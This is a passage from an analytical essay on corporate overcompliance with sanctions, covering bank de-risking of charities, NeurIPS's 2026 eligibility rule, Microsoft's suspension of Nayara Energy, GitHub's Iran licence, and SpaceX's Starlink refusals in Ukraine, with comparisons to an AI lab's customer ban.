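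Finally, a firm may obey sanctions that don't bind it. In 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on Hong Kong's chief executive, Carrie Lam. Most banks in Hong Kong are outside direct American jurisdiction, yet she told local media that she had lost her banking and credit cards and was living on cash. Congress had passed a law threatening secondary sanctions against banks that did significant business with such officials. By November 2024 the Treasury had not named any bank under that law, so the threat alone was apparently enough. American officials probably welcome overcompliance in such cases, since secondary sanctions are meant to make foreign firms behave as if American law applied to them.

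### Six causes of caution

Verdier traces overcompliance to six causes, starting with legal uncertainty. In March 2022 the United States put full sanctions on Herman Gref, the head of Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, which was itself under only partial sanctions. Americans could still do some business with the bank but none with Gref, who had authority over nearly everything it did. As in Verdier's example of an American chief executive in Russia, nobody could be sure that stepping aside from a deal would be enough to comply with the law.

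Enforcement is also uncertain, and a bank that tries to do only what the law requires can look guilty. The Commerce Department fined FedEx for delivering packages that contained controlled goods. FedEx replied that it carried millions of packages a day and didn't know what was in them, but a federal appeals court accepted the department's view that ignorance was no defence. Several foreign banks removed the names of sanctioned countries from payment messages. They later explained that their overseas offices had already checked the payments and only wanted to avoid needless delays in New York, but American authorities treated this as evasion and collected large fines.

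Firms also expect sanctions to change. The United States tightened its sanctions on Russia many times after 2014, so a bank might drop a Russian customer it could still legally serve to avoid having to break a contract later.

A fourth cause is overlapping jurisdictions. A global bank may have to follow American, British and European sanctions at once, and the easiest policy is to apply the strictest rule everywhere. The EU tried to counter this with its Blocking Statute, which forbids European firms to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Verdier reports that the statute may have made the problem worse. A firm that fears penalties from both the US and the EU can leave the market and falsely cite its reputation or the risk of money laundering as the reason, a practice known as "covert compliance".

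The fifth cause is that even a clear rule costs money to apply. In 2011 researchers interviewed compliance officers in South Africa to learn why banks weren't using the simpler identity checks that the law allowed for basic accounts, which were mostly for people on low incomes. *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (De Koker and Casanovas, 2024) summarises the 14 reasons that the study identified. Some banks would have had to change expensive computer systems, while others found a single strict procedure easier to manage. The study concerned money-laundering rules, but the same bank departments often handle both those rules and sanctions.

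The last cause is reputation, which Verdier thinks was behind many of the 2022 departures from Russia. It differs from the other causes because the firm isn't worried about a regulator.

### A small customer and a very large fine

Verdier's economic argument is that a firm weighs what a customer is worth against the cost of checking the customer and the expected penalty:

gain = profit − cost of extra checks − (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

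Suppose a charity that works in Syria earns its bank $2,000 a year. The bank thinks there is a 1 in 20,000 chance each year that one of the charity's payments will break a rule by accident and lead to a case that costs $50 million. If the bank keeps the charity and does no extra checks, it can expect:

$2,000 − ($50,000,000 ÷ 20,000) = $2,000 − $2,500 = −$500

Extra checks might cost $3,000 and cut the risk to 1 in 200,000:

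$2,000 − $3,000 − $250 = −$1,250

A bank loses nothing by closing a small customer's account to avoid sanctions risk, so it does. It would keep an oil trader that carried the same risk but earned the bank $500,000 a year. The policy therefore falls hardest on small customers, who may be no more likely to break the law than large ones.

The bank also can't know that the risk is 1 in 20,000. At 1 in 30,000 the charity would bring in a small profit without extra checks, but no compliance department can measure such a small difference, so it relies on rough signs such as nationality or location. Employees have their own reasons for caution, because an officer is more likely to suffer for approving one bad payment than for refusing a hundred good ones. The bank's calculation also leaves out the people the charity feeds.

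The weak point in this calculation is the assumed $50 million penalty. In 2016 PanAmerican Seed, an Illinois company, agreed to pay the Treasury $4.3 million for selling flower seeds to Iranian distributors without a licence that it would probably have received. With a penalty of that size, the expected cost of keeping the charity as a customer falls to about $216 a year, and the bank should keep it. The enormous fines have mostly been for repeated or deliberate violations. A bank that closes accounts for fear of a fine like BNP Paribas's may be overestimating its risk, though even an investigation that ends without a fine is expensive.

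### What refusals cost other people

The best-documented effects are on aid. In 2016 the Charity and Security Network, an American advocacy group, oversaw a nationally representative survey of US charities. Two-thirds of those with international accounts reported trouble with banking (Nance, Tsingou and Kay, *Heat versus Light*, 2021). The trouble was regular for 15% of them and occasional for another 31%. Late transfers and higher fees were the most common complaints. Transfers to Europe caused more delays than transfers to the Middle East and North Africa, which is hard to explain if banks were mainly avoiding dangerous places.

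Banks sometimes block work that the American government is paying for. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported on only nine organisations delivering US aid in Venezuela, but all nine said that banks had closed their accounts or had delayed or rejected payments over sanctions, even though the Treasury had licensed humanitarian work.

Trade may suffer too. The chapter in Gordon's volume cites a 2024 report from the Centre for Economic Policy Research on 17 European economies. In countries where banks closed many correspondent accounts after the United States stepped up sanctions prosecutions in 2014, export growth fell by about 8 percentage points and import growth by as much as 24.

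The harm can be much more serious when the customer has no alternative supplier. Mölnlycke, a Swedish company, made bandages for people with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease in which the skin blisters and tears easily. No other company made them. American sanctions exempted medical products, but after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, Mölnlycke stopped all exports there because, by Douhan's account, it could no longer find a bank to handle the payments. Douhan reports that children suffered more and that some died.

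Her account draws on a submission from an Iranian legal centre, and the only governments that answered her call for evidence were Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Syria and Zimbabwe, all of which want sanctions lifted. But an American business lobbyist describes the same problem. William Reinsch once ran the National Foreign Trade Council, the association that beat Massachusetts in *Crosby*. In CSIS's *Methinks Thou Dost Comply Too Much*, he recalls a member company that had many Treasury licences for humanitarian trade with Iran but increasingly could not get banks to finance it, because they thought the work too complicated for the money they would make.

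### Does regulation really drive banks away?

Nance and colleagues think the usual account of de-risking is too simple. They agree that it happened, as the number of active correspondent relationships worldwide fell by 22% between 2011 and 2019. But they doubt that money-laundering rules were the main reason, or that the damage was as wide as critics had predicted. Over the same period, the number of payment messages rose by about 45% and the value of payments by about 22%, although the value fell in 78 of 228 countries and territories.

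They also point out that the decline had begun by 2011, before the famous fines. The financial crisis of 2007–08 had forced banks to hold more capital, which made low-profit business less attractive. When the World Bank asked banks in 2015 why relationships were ending, 95% of the large international banks, which were closing accounts, cited concerns about money laundering or terrorist financing. Only 19% of the local and regional banks, which were losing accounts, cited the same concerns, and they ranked profitability higher.

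HSBC's $1.9 billion penalty in 2012, which many people blamed for the retreat, came to 0.07% of the bank's assets, and its profits rose the next year. A US Senate investigation had found that HSBC knowingly neglected its controls.

This is good evidence that money-laundering rules don't explain everything, but much weaker evidence that sanctions weren't a cause. By the International Monetary Fund's count, money-laundering cases made up under 20% of the total in fines above $100 million, and many of the large penalties involved sanctions. The argument from timing is also weaker for sanctions, because Lloyds and Credit Suisse had each paid hundreds of millions of dollars over sanctions in 2009. Profit and regulation are also hard to separate. The charity in the example is unprofitable because checking it is expensive, so a bank that closed its account could give either profit or the rules as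 the reason, and local and global banks may simply describe the same decision differently.

### Who answers for the harm

Verdier thinks that critics worry too much about overcompliance. Officials may tolerate it, or even want some of it, because vague rules are harder to evade and countries such as Russia put state resources into evasion. Another possible reason, he says, is that vague rules create work for lawyers and consultants, who have influence with the agencies. He also distinguishes sanctions from money-laundering controls. Blocking an honest payment does nothing to stop money laundering, but sanctions work partly by hurting a country's economy, so refusing a lawful transaction may still serve the policy. He makes an exception for harm to innocent third parties, such as patients, because neither firms nor officials have enough reason to prevent it.

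Douhan calls overcompliance "a significant new danger to international law and human rights". She believes that most sanctions imposed without the Security Council's approval are themselves illegal. Verdier objects that someone who rejects the sanctions has no separate complaint about firms that exceed them. That criticism is fair, but her argument about responsibility still holds. She suspects that governments sometimes write narrow sanctions because they expect firms to widen them, which lets the governments disown the results. She also holds that companies have a duty to examine how their decisions affect human rights, whatever the sanctions rules say.

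Verdier's account makes her first point more convincing. If officials benefit from vagueness, they share responsibility for the refusals it causes. They may also benefit less than he supposes. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the United States lifted many of its secondary sanctions on Iran. In May 2016 the Secretary of State, John Kerry, met major European banks to encourage them to do business there, but few were interested. American penalties had already cost banks more than $15 billion, and the sanctions binding American firms remained in force. Some banks had also promised US authorities in settlements that they would take on no new high-risk business. Their caution proved wise when President Trump left the agreement two years later, but it meant that Washington could not fully deliver the benefit it had offered Iran. Souter objected in *Crosby* that Massachusetts had taken bargaining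 power away from the President, and frightened banks unintentionally did much the same.

### Remedies that permit but do not compel

The usual American remedy is a *general licence*, a published permission that covers a whole category of dealings without anyone having to apply. These licences had limited effect in Afghanistan. After the Taliban took power in August 2021, banks and suppliers held up aid even though American sanctions applied to the Taliban and not to the whole country. The Treasury issued a handful of licences within weeks and three more in December, but many firms still avoided dealings there.

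In December 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian work from all UN asset freezes. The Treasury issued matching licences across its own programmes and told banks that they could rely on information they collected in the ordinary course of business. This helped by reducing both the cost of checking and the chance of a penalty, but Verdier still expected little from it. A licence allows a bank to process a payment but doesn't require it to, and most aid payments are too small to cover the cost of even modest checks. In the example above, even if the licence removed all legal risk, the charity would remain unprofitable for the bank if confirming that the licence applied still cost $3,000.

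Officials can also write a *comfort letter*, which assures a particular bank that a proposed arrangement won't lead to penalties. In October 2019 the Treasury offered these letters to foreign banks for humanitarian trade with Iran, if they agreed to extensive checks and reporting. A comfort letter has one advantage over an exporter's licence, which is that it is addressed to the bank that has to take the risk. But in guidance published at the same time, the Treasury accused Iran of abusing humanitarian trade and strongly implied that a firm could face sanctions for dealing with the wrong Iranian by mistake. A cautious bank would have given more weight to this warning than to the offer.

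Officials have generally given banks inconsistent guidance. According to Reinsch, Treasury staff pressed foreign banks to comply with sanctions during the Bush and Obama years, then travelled the world under Biden telling them not to overcomply. Unsurprisingly, banks waited to see which message would last.

Moret (2021), in *Time to act*, reviewed more than 40 initiatives and research projects on de-risking and urged policymakers to move some of them beyond discussion. Two proposals would directly change banks' incentives. The chapter in Gordon's volume suggests that the Treasury could penalise firms in humanitarian trade only for wilful violations, and Verdier suggests subsidising compliance checks.

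In 2025 and 2026, the United Nations produced more principles and statements than enforceable duties. Douhan presented guiding principles on sanctions, business and human rights, which Opinio Juris' *Balancing Sanctions and Human Rights* (2025) discusses with the Swedish bandages as an example. In early 2025, a draft resolution at the UN Human Rights Council took note of the principles and expressed deep concern about overcompliance by banks and transport companies. Douhan was still warning the Council about overcompliance in September, according to *Biennial Panel on Unilateral Coercive Measures* (2025), a summary by the Geneva human-rights organisation GCHRAGD. Delegates at a UN debate in October 2026 again asked for clearer limits and humanitarian safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UN delegates seek limits on sanctions and stronger Charter compliance* (2026). A month later, Kazempour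 (2026) wrote in *The Shadow of the Rule* that decisions to overcomply are made in compliance offices and rarely reach a court.

### Fear of a penalty and refusal on principle

A bank may turn away a customer out of fear, and an AI lab may turn away the same customer on a stated principle, but a government can do more to change the bank's decision. It can lower the bank's risk by issuing a licence, or pay for the checks. Neither measure would help the Chinese-owned hotel in Singapore that Anthropic excludes, because the sale is already lawful and Anthropic refuses it on principle.

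When a bank rejects a charity's payment, the bank can blame the Treasury, and the Treasury can answer that it permitted the payment. The hotel at least knows whom to argue with, because Anthropic wrote its ownership rule itself and has no regulator to blame. Anthropic also published its reasons, so critics can assess them. But it says that its policy advances democratic interests, whereas a bank's compliance officer can block a payment to Tehran without having any opinion about Iran.

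A firm's behavior after the law loosens doesn't always show whether it acted from fear or principle. The banks that stayed out of Iran in 2016 had no principle against going back, but they didn't trust the change to last. A firm's own explanation is also unreliable, as the European companies that hid their compliance with American sanctions show. The better evidence of principle is a firm giving up money when it faces no penalty for continuing. By that standard, Anthropic's ban seems to rest mostly on principle, at least for customers such as the hotel.

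## Technology organisations that read sanctions too broadly

Charities have spent years trying to get banks to process lawful payments, with little success. Some technology organisations that turned people away over sanctions have reversed themselves much faster. The AI conference NeurIPS narrowed its rule within four days, after Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott. Microsoft restored an Indian refiner's email when the refiner went to court. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, restored full service in Iran after the US Treasury gave it a licence, though the law had required most of its restrictions there.

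### NeurIPS links to the wrong tool

A California foundation runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious places to publish AI research. On 23 March 2026 the foundation released a handbook for that year's authors, which said that American law prohibited "services", including peer review and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, so NeurIPS could not accept their papers. The handbook linked to a search tool run by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office.

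That tool searches the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), people and organisations whose property the Treasury has blocked, and a collection of lists with narrower consequences. According to OFAC, the collection includes foreigners who have evaded sanctions, foreign banks with restricted access to American correspondent accounts, members of the Palestinian Legislative Council, and Chinese companies with military ties. The list of Chinese companies grew out of the 2020 order that Xiaomi fought. The restrictions described in OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions* concern trading in securities, not reviewing papers by the companies' employees.

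A Huawei engineer who searched for her company's name would have found a match and concluded that NeurIPS no longer wanted her work, although Huawei had previously sponsored the conference. The chipmaker SMIC and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk were also in the database. News reports added to the confusion. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) named Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University among the institutions under American sanctions, but they are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which the tool doesn't search. Tang (2026) wrote in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that the rule applied to the SDN list and that about 873 Chinese entities were on it. Because reporters disagreed about whom NeurIPS had barred, an author with a May deadline had little chance of working it out.

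### The boycott and the apology

On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, urged Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences (Zhan, 2026, *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*). Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference. It also said papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 would not count in applications for its own projects.

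Some researchers outside China joined in. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, had no connection to any listed institution but announced that she would not referee papers that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

NeurIPS was unusually exposed to this kind of pressure because volunteers do its reviewing. In 2025 it had 21,575 submissions and 21,921 technical reviewers (NeurIPS, 2025). China also overtook the United States that year in papers presented, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China. A blog post, *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), points out that a shortage of reviewers makes reviews worse, whereas a conference short of papers can accept a larger share of them.

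The foundation backed down on 27 March. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a tool that covered a "significantly broader set of restrictions than those NeurIPS is actually required to follow". It blamed "miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and our legal team", accepted responsibility and denied that it had intended to exclude more people than the law required.

This explanation is believable because the conference had no obvious reason to shut out a former sponsor, and Baptista reported for Reuters that its earlier restrictions had applied only to SDNs. Unlike a cautious bank, NeurIPS seems mostly to have failed to check what a link led to. It might have found the mistake without a boycott, but that would probably have taken longer than four days.

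The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes SDNs and anyone the conference "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN", but it doesn't define "affiliated". It also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

Even this narrower rule may go beyond what the law requires, because it is unclear whether peer review is a service that sanctions forbid. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, including Iran and Cuba. The reversal helped authors in those countries but did not settle what a journal may do for an SDN. According to the blog post, the legal exemption for informational materials protects a finished paper more clearly than it protects the work of improving one, and no court has decided the point.

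In 2019, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. According to the blog, the department then clarified that its rules did not restrict peer review. That outcome was more secure than the one in 2026, when NeurIPS only corrected its own reading of the law, which a more cautious lawyer could change again.

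In the weeks after the apology, The Wire China reported that CAST still refused to recognise that year's NeurIPS papers. One researcher at a Chinese university told the magazine that it had been hard to decide whether to submit. Another scientist, who had previously helped oversee the conference's reviews, said many colleagues had decided not to submit because a NeurIPS paper might look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. CAST and other national bodies also began asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

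The boycott caused some of this harm. A scientist at a Chinese university that was on no American list could have published at NeurIPS throughout the dispute. After the correction, Huawei's researchers could submit again, but CAST still gave that scientist no credit for a paper there.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the European Union added Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, to its Russia sanctions. The main reason was that the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), more than 6,750 petrol stations. Within days Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara. Its employees lost access to email and the meeting software Teams, and Nayara said it could not properly access its own data.

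EU sanctions prohibit providing a listed company with money or economic resources, a phrase that could plausibly include software licences. The prohibition applies to EU citizens and companies everywhere, and to anyone else for business done at least partly in the EU. It doesn't apply to one Indian company selling to another in India. Nayara's contract appears to have been such a sale, since the company was paying for services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

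EU law might have applied to part of Nayara's service if Microsoft ran that part from a European data centre or needed staff at a European subsidiary to support it. But Microsoft restored the service 12 days after the listing, while Nayara was still under sanctions. Unless Microsoft had rearranged the service in the meantime, it presumably did not believe that EU law prohibited providing it. The suspension was therefore probably a case of an American firm overcomplying with European sanctions, as some European firms do with American ones.

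Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a court temporarily protect one side while a contract dispute goes to arbitration. It argued that Microsoft had breached their contract and asked for an interim injunction to restore the services. S&P Global reported that Nayara also publicly criticised Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and warned of "corporate overreach".

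The court issued notice of the petition on 28 July. Microsoft restored all services two days later, shortly before the hearing, and both companies confirmed this, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). The court then closed the case, but left Nayara free to return to court if the problem recurred and directed Microsoft to deal with any further concerns.

The timing suggests that Microsoft, which has many other customers in India, did not want to explain to an Indian judge why a European regulation overrode an Indian contract. Nayara called the outcome a victory, and in practice it was one. But the court never ruled on whether EU law applied or whether Microsoft had broken the contract, so another Indian company that loses its email this way will have no precedent to cite.

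The case also could not help with Nayara's other suppliers. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported that Nayara had to cut production because it was running out of storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

Microsoft later cut off Israel's Unit 8200 under its own terms of service, so a court ruling on European sanctions would not have changed that decision. Microsoft's refusal to serve Nayara was easier to challenge, because Microsoft had stated no objection of its own to serving it.

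### GitHub asks for permission

In July 2019 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, restricted users in Iran, Syria and other places under American sanctions. GitHub said these users lost private and paid features but could still use public repositories, including those for open-source projects. Some reports, however, described the restrictions as a complete block.

Unlike NeurIPS, GitHub had not obviously misread the law, since the United States barred most business with Iran. GitHub says in its policy on trade controls that sanctions should not affect users "beyond what is required by law". The sanctions were arguably too broad for their purpose. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) explains that when American services become unavailable, Iranians have to use domestic ones that the state can monitor and censor.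 Dissidents, whom the United States says it wants to help, suffer most from this.

GitHub took that argument to OFAC. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company had spent two years showing that its service supported the "enduring US foreign policy of promoting free speech" (MSPoweruser). In January 2021 GitHub announced a licence to offer all its services, free and paid, to individuals and organisations in Iran (GitHub, *Advancing developer freedom*, 2021).

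GitHub believed that all developers should be free to use the site wherever they lived, which is as much a political position on foreign affairs as Anthropic's wish to advance democratic interests. But an American company has to convince the government before it can serve more people than sanctions allow. GitHub could not act fully on its belief until an office with legal power over the sanctions agreed, and officials examined its reasons for two years. A company usually needs nobody's agreement to serve fewer people, so officials never had to examine Anthropic's reasons for its ownership ban.

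Asking for permission gives a decision better authority, but it gives the people affected little part in it. GitHub made its case to American officials in terms of American interests, and Iranian developers had to wait about 18 months for the result. Such a licence also protects only the company that obtained it. A smaller competitor would have needed its own lawyers and two years to get one.

GitHub restored private and paid features for Syrians, and offered them its AI coding assistant, Copilot, only after Washington relaxed its sanctions and export controls on the whole country, more than four years after the Iranian licence. GitHub cited the same principle about developers everywhere when it announced the change. It had held that principle all along, but the US government had not previously allowed it to offer Syrians these services.

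NeurIPS could have tried GitHub's approach for researchers at SDN institutions. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the conference should at least say whether it had asked OFAC for exemptions.

### What an excluded user could do

| | NeurIPS | Microsoft and Nayara | GitHub in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the law require the refusal? | Not beyond SDNs, and perhaps not for all of them | Probably not | Mostly yes |
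| What ended or narrowed it? | A boycott | A court case | A Treasury licence |
| How long did it take? | 4 days | 2 days after the court issued notice | About 18 months |
| Who had to act? | Researchers the conference needed | The customer | The company |

An Iranian programmer who lost access to private GitHub repositories in 2019 could do very little. Suing GitHub would have been hopeless because it was largely obeying the law. In practice, the company itself had to seek a licence to restore service, and a licence would not have obliged it to do so. The programmer's best hope was that GitHub wanted Iranian users enough to spend two years obtaining one, which it did.

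In principle, more people can go to court. A small business in Gujarat that lost its Microsoft account over a mistaken reading of EU sanctions could have made the same contract argument as Nayara. But a few hundred dollars' worth of software doesn't justify a High Court petition, and a supplier has less reason to worry about losing to a small business than to a company that fuels thousands of petrol stations.

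An ordinary researcher could join the NeurIPS boycott at no legal expense, but the Huawei engineer had almost nothing to withhold because the conference had apparently already refused her papers. The pressure came from people NeurIPS still wanted, such as Tan, and from two large societies that could organise them and affect their careers. A lab's excluded customers would find it harder to apply similar pressure, because they pay for the service but don't help to produce it, and they have no payments left to stop once the lab has closed their accounts.

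## Starlink's refusal to cover Crimea in 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine was sending explosive drones against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. It was steering them through Starlink, a satellite internet service that turned out not to work there. Ukraine needed the service within hours, but Elon Musk, who runs Starlink's owner, SpaceX, refused its request to switch it on. By comparison, NeurIPS took four days to correct its rule, and Microsoft took less than two weeks to restore Nayara's email.

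### How Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink

Starlink customers connect through a terminal that exchanges signals with low-orbit satellites. SpaceX divides its coverage into hexagonal cells and can limit service by area, a practice called *geofencing*. A customer who loses service keeps the terminal but can't connect with it. SpaceX therefore controls access much as an AI lab does when it runs a model on its own servers.

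Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, asked Musk on Twitter to provide Starlink service. Musk replied within ten hours that it was on. By May, more than 150,000 Ukrainians were using it every day, according to the Belfer Center. Soldiers used it to talk to their commanders, aim long-range artillery and watch video from drones.

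Ukraine was planning operations around Starlink without having negotiated its terms, and no public agreement specified where the service had to work or who could change its coverage. SpaceX donated 20,000 terminals, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Buying Musk’s Starlink for Ukraine* (2023), and Poland, the United States and other donors supplied more. In October 2022 Musk complained that SpaceX could not pay for the service indefinitely, then announced the next day that it would keep doing so.

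### Walter Isaacson's account and its correction

The refusal became widely known a year later, when Walter Isaacson published his biography of Musk. Isaacson wrote that Musk "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, causing the drones to lose their connection and wash ashore (quoted in Kennedy, *Isaacson's screw-up over Crimea will hurt his book*).

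Musk denied this, writing that the regions in question "were not activated" and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything", as quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. He said that Ukraine had made an emergency request for coverage as far as Sevastopol and that he had turned it down.

Isaacson revised his account twice, according to Fortune (2023). He first said that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea. A day later, he said that he had also been wrong about when Musk set the policy, and that Musk now said it had been in place before the attack.

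The correction did not settle whether Starlink coverage near Crimea had ever been switched on. The Washington Post, which had printed an extract, now wrote that Musk had "already disabled" coverage there before the attack, according to The Daily Wire. That wording implies that someone had switched the service off, while Musk maintained that nobody had ever switched it on. Isaacson based both of his versions on conversations with Musk, so the second doesn't independently confirm Musk's denial. But everyone now agrees that Ukraine discovered the gap in coverage and asked Musk to close it, and that he refused.

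Musk said he refused because he feared that Russia would respond to an attack on its fleet with nuclear weapons, and wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". According to Computing's *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'*, he also said that Starlink was a "civilian system" whose terms of service ban offensive military use. A few days later, he told a conference that American sanctions on Crimea had also prevented SpaceX from offering service there without the US government's approval.

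### Did sanctions law require the refusal?

US sanctions probably required SpaceX to refuse, at least on the night in question. In December 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea, President Obama forbade Americans to supply almost any goods, services or technology to the peninsula. A general licence from the Treasury allowed companies to carry calls and data, but not to sell satellite capacity. SpaceX therefore seems to have needed specific permission to switch Starlink on around Sevastopol, even for an ally. If so, its refusal did not go beyond what the law required, unlike Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara.

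SpaceX could have asked for that permission. The Treasury can license a single transaction, and the Biden administration was already arming Ukraine. Musk has said he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn coverage on, but he has not said that SpaceX sought a licence. GitHub wanted to serve Iranians and spent two years persuading the Treasury to let it. Musk did not want to help with this attack, so the embargo did not stop him from doing anything he wanted to do.

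Reports of Starlink service in Donetsk province give another reason to doubt that sanctions decided the matter. According to people who spoke to Reuters (2025), Starlink had been working that September in Russian-held areas that included part of the province. In February, the United States had imposed an embargo on separatist territory there that was nearly identical to the one on Crimea. If SpaceX was serving any of that territory without a licence, it was not treating such embargoes as an absolute bar. The law may well have required SpaceX to refuse to cover Crimea without being the reason it refused.

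### The reported order to cut coverage near Kherson

The same Reuters investigation described a separate and more serious event in late September 2022, when Ukrainian troops were trying to retake the Kherson region, north of Crimea. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Nicolls reportedly told colleagues "We have to do this", and staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. One source dated this to 30 September, and the other two placed it at about that time.

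Soldiers near the front lost contact, surveillance drones stopped transmitting, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said this was why the army failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. But Ukraine later recaptured the town, along with the city of Kherson.

A SpaceX spokesperson called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any error in it. Musk did not respond to Reuters, but in March 2025 he had written about cutting off Ukraine, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence for an outage is strong, since a signals specialist and a drone expert who were in the region described it on the record, though one remembered it lasting several hours and the other several days. The evidence that Musk ordered it consists of three anonymous accounts that agree with each other. Reuters could not establish his motive, but its sources thought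 he feared nuclear escalation.

If the report is accurate, Musk did near Kherson what Isaacson had wrongly accused him of doing near Crimea. Sanctions cannot justify the decision in Kherson, because the American embargoes at the time did not cover that region.

### The right to stay out of an attack

Musk has a good defence of the Crimea refusal that doesn't depend on sanctions. A company that provides internet access has not agreed to take part in the fighting, and switching on coverage for an attack on particular ships is much closer to fighting than keeping a government's email running. It also puts the company in danger. In September 2022, Russia warned at the United Nations that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation", and SpaceX had to consider its satellites, employees and millions of future customers. It had signed no contract to support the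 operation. If Anthropic is entitled to decline to supply autonomous weapons, it is hard to insist that SpaceX was obliged to help guide explosive boats.

Musk also argued that refusing a request is different from changing the service to thwart someone. He was right, and this difference makes the Kherson order much harder to defend. SpaceX had no duty to plan Ukraine's encirclement of Beryslav, but soldiers had advanced while relying on a service it had supplied for seven months. SpaceX had apparently already cut off service during an operation, which was only a hypothetical danger in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

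Even for Crimea, the defence does not excuse SpaceX's failure to tell Ukraine where coverage stopped. SpaceX's terms contained language about weapons, but the company cannot have been following it in practice while gunners were using Starlink to aim. A public map might have helped the Russians, but SpaceX could have warned the Ukrainian general staff privately. Ukraine would then have guided its drones some other way or kept them in port, and nobody would have had to ask a businessman to decide overnight about an attack on the Black Sea Fleet.

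It is unclear whether Musk judged the danger correctly. Isaacson thought he was "probably" right that the attack would have caused a major war. But on 29 October 2022 Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with drones, damaging Russian warships, and Russia responded by pulling out of an agreement on grain exports for a few days. This makes the nuclear fear look exaggerated, though it does not prove that a September attack would have been safe. Some American officials had shared that fear, so Kennedy goes a little far in writing that Musk was "freelancing his own foreign policy in contradiction of U.S. interests". The Biden administration was also unsure how far to go, but unlike Musk, who only had to tell his engineers, it had to defend its caution to Congress and the voters.

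### The Pentagon becomes a customer

On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had hired SpaceX to provide satellite communications for Ukraine. It kept the terms secret on security grounds, according to Defense News (2023). A US official later told Bloomberg that the contract ran for a year and was worth $23 million (The Japan Times, 2024). By 2025, the research firm Quilty Space put the Pentagon's agreement with SpaceX for Ukraine at $537 million.

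The US government thus became a paying customer that could, in principle, bargain over coverage. Musk seemed to welcome this. He wrote in September 2023 that Starlink should remain a civilian network, while Starshield, a more secure version that SpaceX was building for national-security customers, would be owned by the US government and controlled by the military. Under that arrangement, a government official would decide on requests like the one about Sevastopol.

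The Senate Armed Services Committee began looking into the Crimea refusal that month, after Isaacson's book came out. The committee does not seem to have published any findings. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said the military needed assurances in its contracts that commercial systems would be available in wartime. Because the Ukraine contract was secret, outsiders could not tell whether it contained such assurances.

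Washington treated SpaceX very differently from how it later treated Anthropic. The Pentagon did not call SpaceX a supply-chain risk for withholding service from an ally. SpaceX had no equal in satellite internet and launched much of the government's hardware, so buying more control was easier than replacing the company.

### Who slowed Starshield in 2026?

For about three years there was little public dispute over who controlled the arrangement. On 13 October 2026, Ukrainian drones that relied on Starshield began losing their connection when they flew fast. The limit settled at about 160 kilometres an hour, roughly half the top speed of some of the most-used drones, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). Interceptors could no longer catch the faster Russian attack drones, and units cancelled missions. At the time, the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine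 to stop bombing Russian refineries because the President blamed the strikes for high fuel prices before the midterm elections.

Musk said on 15 October that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limits were up to the military or the President. That day, two American officials and a Western one said the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from the White House, but did not name who gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official replied that the President had made no such request. Five days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk himself had ordered the slowdown, as quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine Starlink Slowdown* (2026).

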